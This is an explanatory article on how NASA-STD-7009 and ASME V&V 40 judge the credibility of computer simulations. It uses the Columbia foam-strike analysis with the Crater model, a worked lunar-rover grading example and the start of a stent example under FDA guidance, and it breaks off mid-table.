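# Credibility standards for computational models at NASA and in medical-device regulation

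## What does it mean to call a simulation credible?

Credibility standards for computational models are published rules for judging how far people may rely on a computer simulation when they make a decision. Engineers simulate what they cannot easily test, such as a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere or a heart valve flexing for years inside a patient. NASA wrote one such standard, NASA-STD-7009, for its own engineering, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote another, V&V 40, for medical devices. Under both, an assessor weighs the evidence behind a model, the conditions in which people tested it and the harm that a wrong answer could do. The same question of credibility arises for models learned from data, and becomes pressing if people want to use them to check plans written by an AI system, although neither standard grew out of artificial intelligence.

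The accident that prompted NASA's standard is also the easiest way into the vocabulary.

### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 on mission STS-107. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck the left wing. Ground cameras filmed the strike, but none showed the impact clearly. Columbia stayed in orbit for 16 days, then broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives a day-by-day account of how engineers tried during the flight to work out whether the strike mattered.

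Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used the film to make two estimates of the foam's size, 20 by 20 by 2 inches and 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and estimated its speed at about 750 feet per second. These estimates later proved very accurate. Predicting the damage to the shuttle's heat shield was harder. The shield consisted of light, brittle tiles over most of the underside and panels of a much tougher material, reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), along the front edge of the wing.

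For the tiles Boeing had a program called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate. It descended from an equation that engineers had developed in 1966, during the Apollo programme, for the pits that micrometeoroids make. Between 1979 and 1985 engineers modified the equation for shuttle tiles:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρₚ^0.27 · (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, and ρₚ is its density. V is the component of the projectile's velocity perpendicular to the surface, and V₀ is the velocity it needs to break the tile's coating. S is the tile's compressive strength, and ρₜ is its density. The constant 0.0195 comes from fitting the equation to experiments, not from theory.

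In those experiments, engineers dropped ice on tiles in 1978 and fired foam at them in 1979 and 1999. No projectile was larger than three cubic inches, and each shot hit a single tile, although the shuttle's tiles sit side by side in groups. Nobody tested anything larger because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle. Within this range, Crater predicted more damage than the engineers measured, so they classed it as a "conservative" tool. They usually used it to judge whether small debris, mostly ice from the tank, would threaten the shuttle during launch, and before STS-107 nobody had used it on a mission already in orbit.

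The foam was far outside the range of sizes tested. Boeing's larger estimate of its volume was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the biggest test piece, and the Board's best estimate was 400 times. Boeing had certified the engineer who ran the program, Crater, but he had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. He did not consult the more experienced group in Huntington Beach, California, which had performed or overseen Crater analyses until that flight.

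Crater predicted that the foam might have gone more than three inches into areas where the tile was less than two inches thick, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. Taken literally, this meant that bare aluminium would be exposed to the heat of re-entry.

The engineers did not take Crater's prediction literally. Boeing (2003) reported in its briefing slides that Crater showed several tiles stripped down to their densified layer, the stronger material at the base of each tile, but added that the "program was designed to be conservative". On another slide, titled *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, the team noted that Crater had significantly overpredicted penetration of the tile coating in tests. But lower on the same slide, the team also noted that foam with enough mass and speed can break the coating and then do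 significant damage.

The engineers had two reasons to discount Crater's prediction. The weaker was its record of overprediction, which came entirely from small projectiles. The stronger was that Crater's equation leaves out the tile's densified layer, so a real tile would presumably resist more than the equation allows. But no test had measured how much that layer helps against a block of this size, so the engineers could not tell whether the true hole would be slightly or much shallower than predicted.

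Engineers used a separate formula for the RCC panels on the wing's front edge. It was similar to Crater and had been calibrated in 1984 by firing ice cylinders, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, at RCC. Its purpose was to help designers choose how thick the panels should be. For STS-107, the formula predicted that debris would penetrate RCC at any impact angle above 15 degrees. Another group of analysts had traced the foam's possible paths, and twelve of their scenarios ended on tile and only one on RCC, at an angle of 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged, without a further calculation, that foam hitting at 21 degrees would not penetrate. Some engineers were uncomfortable with that judgment, but the team still concentrated on the tiles.

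On 24 January the team presented its findings to the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group for the flight. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that the piece was hundreds of times larger than anything in Crater's database, but concluded that their limited analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. An hour later the manager summarised this aloud, without the charts, for the senior managers who ran the mission. By the Board's account, nobody at that meeting asked a technical question.

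After the accident, investigators for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board used a gas gun at the Southwest Research Institute to fire 1.67-pound foam blocks at RCC panels that had flown on other shuttles. The shot at panel 6 left a 5.5-inch crack, which would probably not have let in enough hot gas to do serious harm. The shot at panel 8, at 777 feet per second and an angle of about 25 degrees, made a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches. Wreckage and sensor data already pointed to panel 8 as the place where the wing had failed. The Board judged NASA's existing tools, including Crater, inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the heat shield and recommended that the agency develop and validate physics-based models instead.

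It is only partly true that Crater gave the right warning and engineers suppressed it. The warning was about tiles, but the fatal hole was in an RCC panel, which Crater does not cover. The test on panel 8 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the predicted three-inch holes. The ice formula came closer to a correct warning, since it predicted penetration at the angle in question, but it had never been tested against foam. The analysts had no model tested under conditions like those of the actual strike, and their caveats about this were lost between one meeting and the next.

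### The terms, applied to the case

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current edition of NASA-STD-7009, has definitions that closely fit the case.

A *model* is a description or representation of a system. A *computational model* is a model implemented in software, and a *simulation* is one run of it. Crater, for example, is a computational model with only one equation. Running it with one set of debris dimensions, one speed and one angle is one simulation.

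The *real-world system* is what the model represents, including any relevant surroundings. For Crater, this was a tile and a small projectile. The question on STS-107 concerned a wing, with groups of tiles, door seals and RCC panels, and a projectile the size of a large cool box. Much of the trouble lies in this mismatch, which existed before anyone entered the inputs.

A *referent* is what people compare the model's results with, usually measurements. V&V 40 calls this a *comparator*. NASA accepts measurements of the system itself or of a similar system, and even the output of a more detailed model, but if the system is only similar, people also have to judge how similar it is. Crater's referent was the set of ice and foam shots at single tiles. The referent for the RCC formula was a set of ice shots, so the argument over foam at 21 degrees was about whether ice is a close enough stand-in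 for foam.

*Verification* means checking that programmers implemented the model correctly and that its numerical errors are acceptable. For a one-line equation like Crater's, a few hand calculations would settle most of this, and nothing in the Board's account suggests a coding error. Verification does not test whether the equation itself is accurate.

NASA defines *validation* as determining how accurately a model represents the real world from the perspective of the model's intended uses. In *calibration*, engineers instead adjust the model's parameters to make its results agree better with the referent. The Board says Crater's small test pieces were used for both calibration and validation. When the same tests serve both purposes, agreement between model and test is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers tuned the model to produce it.

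The *domain of validation* is the region of input conditions enclosed by the points at which model and referent agreed. The Board published Crater's limits beside the values for STS-107, and the comparison is instructive:

| Quantity | Limit for Crater | STS-107 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
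| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

Speed, density and proportions were all within range, and of the equation's own inputs only the diameter was outside, at three times its limit. But diameter matters a lot in this equation. If the other terms stay fixed, including the ratio L/d, the predicted depth is proportional to d, so the equation predicts that a six-inch projectile will make a hole three times as deep as a two-inch one of the same shape. Nobody knew whether real tiles behave this way, because nobody had fired a six-inch projectile at one.

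A program will usually still return an answer for inputs outside its domain of validation. NASA uses the term *limits* for the wider range of inputs over which a model produces results. No comparison with measurements supports an answer that falls within the limits but outside the domain of validation, as Crater's answer for the foam did. NASA later built a more detailed model of foam hitting tile. According to Tech Briefs, it covers three specific types of foam, and its inputs include the foam's mass, speed and angle of impact, the type of tile and whether the tile has already flown. Even this model does not cover a fourth type of foam.

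The remaining two terms describe the decision that the model supports. *Model influence* is how much the decision rests on the model rather than on other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong. *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, a slide presentation by Zang, Barth and other members of the team that wrote the NASA standard, gives the original 2008 wording. Under that wording, influence is minor where engineers have ample test or flight data for the real system in its real environment, and controlling where they have no such data for essential aspects of the system. At the highest level of consequence, a poor decision may lead to deaths or the loss of the vehicle. Influence and consequence together make up *model risk*, which NASA calls *criticality*.

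The consequence for Columbia was plainly of the worst kind, but the models' influence is more arguable. Engineers set aside what both formulas gave at face value and relied on their own judgement. But that judgement consisted of claims about the formulas (that they overstate damage, that ice is worse than foam), and the engineers had little else to go on. They asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, which could have given them more evidence, and managers declined. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, wrote to colleagues that without better images all the analyses "will retain significant uncertainties". A good picture of the damage would not have made Crater any more accurate, but the decision would have depended less on it, which would have been nearly as useful to the people deciding.

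### Credible for what?

NASA's standard defines *credibility* as the quality that elicits belief or trust in a model's results. In ordinary speech, people attribute that quality to the model itself, as they might call a thermometer reliable. Crater shows why this is a mistake. If a sliver of ice fell from the tank during a launch, trusting Crater would be reasonable, because the tests cover pieces of that size, the known errors are on the safe side, and a false alarm would waste only some time and money. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers applied the same equation, with the same constant and test record, to a block 400 times larger. The reasons for trust no longer held, even though Crater itself had not changed.

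Calling a model "conservative" can obscure the conditions under which it was tested. Engineers had observed that Crater overstated the damage from debris of up to three cubic inches. The briefing slide presented this as a built-in property of the program, which would hold for debris of any size. The Board was more careful, saying that Crater's predictions are conservative within its validated limits and that its precision outside them is unknown. Outside those limits, Crater might therefore understate the damage.

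Tying a model's credibility to a particular use does not mean starting from nothing each time. If every new question called for new experiments, there would be little point in simulating anything. Evidence from earlier uses carries over as far as it is relevant to the new one, and somebody has to check how far that is. Newton's laws seem to deserve trust across the board, and nobody revalidates them before designing a bridge. This is because physicists have validated them over centuries across an enormous domain and know its limits, such as speeds near that of light. Crater's domain of validation was far smaller, but the difference is one of degree.

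NASA has a set of terms for that check. A model's *intended use* is the purpose its developers expect it to serve, its *permissible use* covers the purposes for which NASA formally allows it, and a *proposed use* is a particular application someone now has in mind. A proposed use becomes an *accepted use* if an assessment finds the model sufficient for it. V&V 40 has a single term, *context of use*, for the role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. In either set of terms, the foam analysis was a proposed use far from the intended one. The decision to go ahead fell largely to an engineer who had doubts about it and had one weekend to work.

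The same reasoning applies to a navigation app. Suppose it estimates that a drive will take 40 minutes, and its estimates for that route are usually right to within ten. That is accurate enough for someone meeting a friend for lunch, who risks little by being late. It is not accurate enough for someone catching the only flight that will get them to a wedding to leave 45 minutes before the gate closes, because the drive could take 50. If it snows and the app's estimates come from journeys on clear roads, the ten-minute margin is no longer reliable, and the estimate may not be good enough even for lunch. High stakes and unfamiliar conditions are separate reasons for asking more of a model, and Columbia's engineers faced both.

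### The two documents and whom they bind

Zang and colleagues write that work on the NASA standard began in May 2005 because of the Columbia accident and wider worries about how the agency used simulations. They say its main goal is to ensure that people making critical decisions are told how credible the results are, which the briefings of 24 January 2003 had failed to do. NASA's Chief Engineer issued the first permanent version in 2008 and has revised it since. The standard covers models of any kind, and NASA highly recommends it where a model supports critical decisions about space systems. It applies only where a programme's own directives require it or a contract cites it, as NASA's contract with Lockheed Martin for the Orion spacecraft did. A programme may adjust the requirements with formal approval.

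According to ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation*, manufacturers of medical devices send simulation results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as part of the case for a product, and in 2016 the agency issued guidance on how to report them. The guidance did not settle how much evidence a model needs. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues write that the lack of agreement on this point had held back the use of models, particularly with regulators, so the FDA and ASME worked with device companies and software providers on a common method. The result was V&V 40, a voluntary standard that ASME published in 2018 as *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*. Its central rule is that the more a decision relies on a model, and the worse the consequences if that decision is wrong, the more credible the model should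 be. NASA uses the same two considerations.

The law does not require manufacturers to follow V&V 40, but the FDA recognises it and has based its own final guidance on the standard's main concepts. A company that doesn't follow it therefore has to persuade reviewers in some other way. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA issues final guidance assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation*, the guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms but not standalone machine learning models.

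## How does NASA's standard grade a model and its results?

After the Columbia accident, NASA assessed which of the accident investigation board's findings applied to the rest of the agency and published the results in January 2004 as *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*. The standard is NASA's response to the fourth action in that report. According to the standard's handbook (NASA, 2026), the agency wanted to improve how people across the agency develop, document and operate models. In a September 2006 memo, the Chief Engineer's office added that the standard should include a common method for assessing credibility.

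An interim version followed in December 2006, and the first permanent one in July 2008. In July 2016, NASA reorganised the text and numbered its 39 requirements. The current edition, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024 and has 43 requirements. Among other changes, teams must now log a model's defects from discovery to closure. The handbook first appeared in 2013, after its writers had tried the standard on four live projects, including a model of Orion's crew capsule landing on water. The handbook's February 2026 edition matches 7009B and adds guidance on AI models.

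Of the 43 requirements, 31 require a team to keep some record, plan, data set or user guide, and nine govern what goes into the report to decision makers. Only three require the team to do something with the model itself: verify it, validate it, and either stay within its permissible uses and tested conditions or attach a warning to the results. NASA says that a requirement to record an activity does not make the activity compulsory. A team that ran no sensitivity analysis can comply by writing that down, but the grades will reflect the omission.

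### Placing the model in the criticality matrix

Suppose engineers are designing a small rover that has to survive the two-week lunar night. If its battery cools below −20 °C, the rover is lost. The engineers have a thermal model that predicts how cold the battery will get, and the project manager wants to use it to decide whether the rover needs one heater or two.

The team first records the model's intended use, including the decision that its results will inform. It then assesses criticality, that is, influence and consequence together. NASA gives a sample matrix:

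| Influence of the model | I: Negligible consequence | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| 4: Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| 3: Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| 2: Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| 1: Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

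A model in a red cell is a clear candidate for following every requirement in the standard. For a model in a yellow cell, the project's managers decide whether it should do so with the delegated Technical Authority, an official who acts as a check on them. For a model in a green cell, there is no critical need to apply the standard, though the team may still use it as a guide. Projects may adjust the matrix or use another method, as long as they record which one they used.

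The consequence scale covers injury, hardware, equipment, facilities, schedule, cost and several other kinds of harm. At level I, nothing of importance happens and the mission meets all its success criteria. At level V, somebody dies or suffers permanent disability, or hardware is a total loss, or the mission misses most or all of its criteria. NASA lets each project put numbers on these levels. In NASA's example for cost, level I is no impact and level V is an overrun of more than 15 per cent of the programme's budget.

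The influence scale rates a model's influence by what other evidence the decision maker has. At level 5, there are no data on the real system in its real environment, no data on a similar system, and no other model. At level 1, there are ample flight or test data on the real system in its real environment, or some such data together with data on similar systems and credible results from another model. Level 5 is harder to reach than under the 2008 wording, because when engineers have no test data on the real system, the model's influence now drops to level 4 if they have ample data on a similar system or credible results from a second model.

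The levels in between depend on whether there is "limited", "some" or "ample" data. Appendix D doesn't define these words numerically, so two assessors could disagree by a level. Often this won't matter, because the colour stays the same. It matters most in the catastrophic column between levels 2 and 3, where yellow turns to red.

Losing the rover would destroy the hardware and end the mission, so the consequence is level V. The rover has never been through a lunar night, but the engineers have run a prototype through twelve simulated nights in a vacuum chamber. They count this as ample data on a similar system, and they have no second model, so the influence is level 4 and the cell is red. An assessor who thought twelve nights too few might choose level 5, but the cell would still be red.

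More testing can move a model down the matrix even if the model doesn't change. If engineers had operated an identical rover through several lunar nights, the thermal model's influence would fall to level 1 and its cell would turn yellow. NASA can seldom test this much because its systems are often one of a kind, with few chances to fly again. The handbook contrasts this with commercial aviation, where many hours of flight testing can make up for weaknesses in a model. NASA's engineers therefore rely on models more than engineers in most industries do.

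### Eleven factors, in two assessments

NASA holds that people can assess credibility only indirectly, through the factors that contribute to it. From many candidates, the agency chose eleven that it judged to be among the most important, largely independent of one another, and open to objective assessment.

| Assessment | Factor | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Data pedigree | Can the team trace the data it built the model from, and are they good enough? |
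| Capability | Verification | Did the team implement the model correctly? |
| Capability | Validation | Do the results match the referent, and how close is the referent to the real system? |
| Capability | Development technical review | Who reviewed the development work, how formally and how independently? |
| Capability | Development process and product management | How well did the team control its processes, documents and versions? |
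| Results | Use assessment | How well does the proposed use fit the permissible uses and earlier uses? |
| Results | Input pedigree | Can the analysts trace the data they fed into this run, and are they good enough? |
| Results | Uncertainty characterisation | Have the analysts found the sources of uncertainty and carried them through to the results? |
| Results | Results robustness | How well do the analysts know which inputs the results are sensitive to? |
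| Results | Use and analysis technical review | Who reviewed this use of the model, how formally and how independently? |
| Results | Use process and product management | How well did the analysts control their processes, documents and versions? |

Until 2024, teams made a single assessment once they had results, grading all the factors together. The 2016 edition sorted those factors into three categories, for development, use and supporting evidence. NASA split the assessment in two because some teams only build and release a model, while others only use a model that somebody else built. Builders now carry out the capability assessment no later than release, so users can see the model's weaknesses before running it. Users carry out the results assessment each time they have results to report, and the decision maker receives both assessments. The rover's thermal engineers both build and use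 their model, but they still have to finish the capability assessment before they start using it.

Many teams build their models inside a commercial software package. NASA warns that they sometimes give the package too little attention, and asks assessors to consider both the package and the model built with it.

Each factor has five levels, usually numbered from 0 to 4. Level 4 means the best evidence and the most rigorous work, and level 0 means "insufficient evidence". A model may therefore get a 0 for validation because nobody compared it with measurements, rather than because it failed a comparison.

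A factor reaches a level only if the evidence meets all of that level's conditions, so meeting two of three leaves it at the level below. NASA also advises against combining the grades of different factors into one.

### Setting thresholds

To judge whether a grade is good enough, a project needs thresholds, the lowest acceptable level for each factor. NASA requires a record of these thresholds among the model's acceptance criteria, alongside the criteria for verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity. The project's managers define these criteria and the Technical Authority approves them. The criticality assessment is meant to inform the choice of thresholds, but no table converts a red cell into specific levels.

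If thresholds are set early, developers who know that validation has to reach level 3 can budget for the tests, and they won't spend money raising a factor above level 2 when that is all it needs. Although NASA doesn't say so explicitly, setting thresholds early also keeps a project from choosing them after seeing the grades, when it would be tempted to pick ones the model has already reached.

NASA sets no minimum level for any factor, even for a model in a red cell. It requires only that teams determine the levels and report them. A project may use a model that misses several thresholds, but it must report this to the decision maker.

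For the rover, the project asks for level 3 on eight of the eleven factors. It accepts level 2 on the two management factors and on the review of this use, because the same small team is doing all the work and the managers would rather spend the money on tests.

### What each level asks for

Six of the factors are about the evidence for the model and its results, and the other five are about who checked the work, how well the team managed it and whether the model suits the task. Grades in the first group depend mostly on how much of the model the evidence covers and how closely that evidence relates to the real system.

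Data pedigree covers the data used to build the model. At level 1 the team can trace some of its data to informal documents and knows the source of all the significant data, but it may not have estimated any uncertainties. At level 2 it can trace most of the data to formal documents and has at least estimated all the uncertainties. (The requirement is "some" data in NASA's summary table but "most" in the full definition.) At level 3 it can trace all the data to a sufficiently representative referent, and the significant data are accurate and precise enough. At level 4 it can trace all the data to the real system, and all the data, not just the significant data, are accurate and precise enough. Input pedigree has the same levels for the data that users feed into a run.

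The rover's engineers measured the insulation and the heater on samples from the production batch. For the paint on the camera mast, they rely on a supplier's tests of a similar paint, with a wide uncertainty. These weaker data keep data pedigree from level 4, but it still reaches level 3 because the paint hardly affects the battery. The inputs for this use, such as the ground temperatures at the landing site, also reach level 3.

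Verification has two parts. In code verification, programmers check that the software does what the design calls for, for example by testing each unit separately and retesting old features after every change. In solution verification, they look for numerical errors and human mistakes, such as a mistyped input. Level 1 requires only informal checks with some documentation. At level 2, the team follows documented practices to check every component, feature and coupling, and most of the important errors are within the project's requirements. At level 3, the practices are "rigorous" and cover the whole model end to end, and all the important errors are within requirements. Level 4 requires "reliable" practices, with every error within requirements. NASA doesn't define "rigorous" or "reliable", so an assessor will find it easier to tell levels 3 and 4 apart by the errors than by the practices.

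A thermal model divides the rover into small blocks and calculates the heat that flows between them. When the engineers halve the size of the blocks, the predicted battery temperature changes by 0.1 °C, well within the 0.5 °C the project allows. The temperature of a wheel hub changes by more than its allowance, but nothing depends on that temperature. Verification is therefore at level 3.

For validation, level 1 needs no measurements. The team has to state the problem clearly and show that the concept behind the model is sound, which NASA calls conceptual validation, and it cannot claim a higher level without this. Comparison with a referent begins at level 2:

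| Validation level | Where the measurements come from | How much of the operating range they cover | Which results have to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A representative system | Points within the range | At least some of the important ones |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the range | All the important ones |
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment | The whole range | All of them |

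A more detailed model's results can be used in place of measurements at any of these levels, provided that the detailed model meets the same level itself. This matters for surrogate models, which people often fit to the output of a slower, more detailed model. If the rover's engineers built a fast surrogate of their thermal model to plan each day's driving, using the thermal model as the referent could not give the surrogate a better validation grade than the thermal model has. The detailed model must be validated in the same way, so the chain of comparisons must eventually end in measurements.

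The project largely decides what counts as a match. At a minimum, NASA requires the uncertainty interval around the model's average result to overlap the interval around the average measurement. This is a weak test if the intervals are wide. Suppose the model predicts −6 °C for the battery and the prototype's sensors show −4 °C. The comparison fails if each figure is uncertain by half a degree either way but succeeds if each is uncertain by two degrees, although the model is no closer to the measurement. A project therefore needs its own criterion, such as a maximum difference of one degree, and NASA requires the project to record one.

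The rover's model passes that kind of test in the chamber. It matches the measurements for every important temperature, and the test points cover a large part of the conditions the rover will meet. Both would be good enough for level 3. But the measurements come from the prototype, not the rover that will fly, so the all-or-nothing rule keeps validation at level 2.

For level 1 in uncertainty characterisation, analysts have to identify the sources of uncertainty in the inputs and describe them in words. For level 2 they have to quantify most of these sources, classify them correctly as aleatory (variation in the system itself) or epistemic (lack of knowledge), and use a simplified method to work out how they affect the output. For level 3 they have to carry all known sources through the model and report numerical uncertainties for most of the outputs. Level 4 adds a statistical analysis for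 all outputs, after the analysts have validated the method used to carry the uncertainties through the model.

Analysts usually reach level 3 by Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The rover's analysts reach it with 5,000 runs, in which the lowest battery temperature averages −14 °C and falls between −18 °C and −10 °C in 95 per cent of runs.

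Despite its name, results robustness grades how well the analysts know what the results are sensitive to, not how stable the results are. A model whose answer changes greatly with one input could reach level 4 if the analysts had measured all its sensitivities. At level 1 they estimate sensitivities by analogy with similar problems. The higher levels depend on how many of the variables and parameters they have examined and quantified. As a guideline, NASA defines "few" (level 2) as less than 20 per cent, "many" (level 3) as 20 to 50 per cent, and "most" (level 4) as more than 50 per cent. Levels 3 and 4 also require the analysts to know many or most of the largest sensitivities and to have tested some parameters in combination, since two small changes can matter more together than separately.

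The analysts have varied seven of the thermal model's 40 parameters, one at a time. That is 17.5 per cent, so robustness is at level 2. Varying an eighth would bring the share to 20 per cent, but robustness would still not reach level 3 because the analysts have not tested any combinations of parameters.

The two review factors get level 1 for an informal internal review, level 2 for a formal internal one and level 3 for an independent one. At level 4, the independent reviewers also grade the factors themselves and reproduce the outcomes. NASA does not require any review, and it concedes that grading these factors may take considerable judgement, since different people may have looked at different parts of a model over several years. The two management factors progress from informal processes to formal ones, then to processes whose compliance the team measures, and finally to processes that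 the team improves using those measurements. The use assessment compares the proposed use with the model's earlier uses and the conditions in which people have checked it. The rover's model gets level 2 because teams had used it before only for a warmer landing site.

The complete set of grades for the rover looks like this:

| Factor | Threshold | Grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 3 | 3 | 0 |
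| Verification | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Validation | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Development technical review | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Development management | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Use assessment | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uncertainty characterisation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Results robustness | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Use technical review | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Use management | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three factors miss their thresholds by one level. The surplus in development management does not make up for them, because well-kept documents are not evidence of how the flight rover will behave in the cold. NASA suggests showing the grades and thresholds side by side in bar charts or radar plots so that people can discuss the reasons for each gap.

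### What the decision maker has to hear

The report to the decision maker starts with the best estimate and a statement of its uncertainty. The analysts may give the uncertainty as a number or describe it in words, and they must explain how they arrived at it. If they have neither a number nor a description, they must say so. The report also includes the grades from both assessments, the gaps between grades and thresholds, the findings of any technical reviews, and the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model. The analysts must also report the risks of relying on the results and the reasons for accepting them.

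Some problems call for an explicit warning and at least a rough estimate of their effect. These include missed acceptance criteria, broken assumptions, inputs beyond the model's limits, unexplained error messages, an unfavourable use assessment, known but unfixed defects and any requirement that the project waived. A complete lack of evidence on any of these points also calls for a warning.

When people use a model outside its permissible uses or tested conditions, the analysts have to attach a notice to the results, which NASA calls a placard. It states what type of limit they exceeded, how far they exceeded it and how this affects the results. If this rule had bound the shuttle programme in 2003, Boeing would have had to state on its Crater charts that the foam's diameter was three times the largest ever tested, and to assess what that meant for the predicted depth. A placard should stay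 with the result, unlike the engineers' spoken caveat about size, which got lost between meetings.

NASA recommends, but does not require, that teams include dissenting technical opinions about the results and end with a statement of whether the results are credible enough for the intended use. These two items would have been among the most important on Columbia. Because they are optional, a team that disagrees about its model can comply without mentioning the disagreement, unless a technical review has identified it.

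The rover's manager would learn that the battery's lowest temperature is likely to be about −14 °C, and that 95 per cent of the runs fall between −18 °C and −10 °C, so the cold end is two degrees above the limit. The manager would also see the three gaps and a placard. The ground at the landing site cools to −190 °C, but the chamber went down only to −170 °C. The engineers think the model's error could grow by a degree or two over those last 20 degrees, because the heat should leak out by the same paths, but they have not tested this.

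The remaining margin is about one or two degrees. The manager could add the second heater and accept the extra mass. The team could instead test the flight rover itself in a colder chamber, which would extend the tested range to the conditions at the site and, if the results matched, bring validation to level 3. Testing more parameters, including some in combination, needs no hardware and might close the robustness gap within days. The manager could also fly with one heater on the present evidence, and the reasons for accepting that risk would then be recorded.

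## How do medical-device regulators decide how much evidence a model needs?

FDA reviewers do not rerun the simulations that manufacturers submit for new devices. According to *Advancing Regulatory Science With Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, they typically have tens and sometimes hundreds of test reports to read, so they depend on the manufacturer's account of its model. A company could report everything the 2016 guidance asked for and still not make its case. Some companies had chosen an unsuitable scope for the model, and others had done verification and validation that did not support its intended use. Manufacturers told the agency that they still did not know how much evidence would be enough.

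ASME set up a subcommittee to work on this. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the drafting years, lists more than 40 members. Three worked at the FDA, one had a NASA affiliation, and most of the others came from device makers, software companies and engineering consultancies. Other ASME standards already explained how to verify and validate a model, so the subcommittee concentrated on how much verification and validation a particular use calls for. The FDA later built on the resulting standard, V&V 40, in its guidance *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), which staff explained in a webinar of the same title (2024).

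### From a question to a level of risk

Suppose a company has designed a stent, a metal mesh tube that doctors expand inside a narrowed artery to hold it open. The stent comes in twelve sizes. Heartbeats squeeze it slightly, nearly 400 million times in ten years, and one of its thin struts might eventually crack.

Under V&V 40, the company first states its *question of interest*, the question or decision that the model will help with. One example from the FDA's webinar is whether the device is resistant to fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial (inward or outward) loads. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The FDA also says that the question should be about the real world, not the model, which is easy to get wrong. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, engineers assessed a model of the plates that surgeons use to mend broken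 ribs. They first asked whether a design change, such as a different number of holes, would make a plate perform worse in a bending test, which is a question about plates. They then asked whether the validated model could accurately predict how new shapes would perform. This second question is about the model, so a company that started with it would not yet have said what it wants to decide.

Next, the company writes down the *context of use*, which covers what it will model, the main inputs and outputs, where the inputs come from, and whether other evidence will also help answer the question. The stent company will calculate the strain in the struts for all twelve sizes. It will then divide the strain the metal can endure by the predicted strain to get a fatigue safety factor for each size. A stent with a factor above 1 should survive. The company will also run a physical fatigue test on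 the size with the lowest factor.

The third step is to assess model risk. The FDA recommends a grid of influence and consequence for this, and the company might draw one like this:

| Influence of the model | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | medium | medium-high | high |
| Medium | medium-low | medium | medium-high |
| Low | low | medium-low | medium |

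The FDA recommends rating the consequence by both the severity of the harm, usually to the patient, and its probability. Manufacturers already consider both under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. A broken strut could injure the artery or start a clot, so the company rates the consequence as high.

It rates the model's influence as medium, because a physical test will back up the model for the size most likely to fail. The influence could arguably be high, since the model is also used to choose which size to test. It would clearly be high if the company did no fatigue tests. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* considers using simulations in this way, to replace laboratory tests that the international standard for heart valves recommends. When the model is part of a device's software, its influence is at the lower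 end if doctors are meant to weigh the software's output against other information, and high if the output alone determines the treatment.

The stent model has medium influence and high consequence, so its risk is medium-high. Despite the name, this rating does not include how likely the model is to be wrong. The company investigates the model's accuracy in the rest of the procedure. When a participant in the FDA's webinar asked about this, Pras Pathmanathan, the FDA scientist presenting the guidance, replied that the consequence has nothing to do with the model and depends only on the question.

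If the company can't afford the evidence that a medium-high risk calls for, it can go back and change the context of use, a loop included in the subcommittee's slides. For example, the company could run fatigue tests on every size and use the model only to help explain the results. The model's influence would then be low, and its risk would fall to medium without any change to the model.

### The thirteen factors

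Once the company knows the risk, it sets a goal for each of V&V 40's credibility factors. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists thirteen:

| Group | Factor | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: code | Software quality assurance | Does the software work properly and give repeatable results? |
| Verification: code | Numerical code verification | Does the code get the right answer on problems with known solutions? |
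| Verification: calculation | Discretisation error | How much error comes from dividing space and time into small steps? |
| Verification: calculation | Numerical solver error | How much error comes from the solver's settings, such as when it stops refining an answer? |
| Verification: calculation | Use error | Did the analysts mistype an input or misread an output? |
| Validation: model | Model form | Are the equations, shapes and simplifications suitable? |
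| Validation: model | Model inputs | How uncertain are the inputs, and how sensitive are the results to them? |
| Validation: comparator | Test samples | How many items did the team test, how varied were they, and how well did it measure them? |
| Validation: comparator | Test conditions | How many conditions did the team test, how varied were they, and how well did it measure them? |
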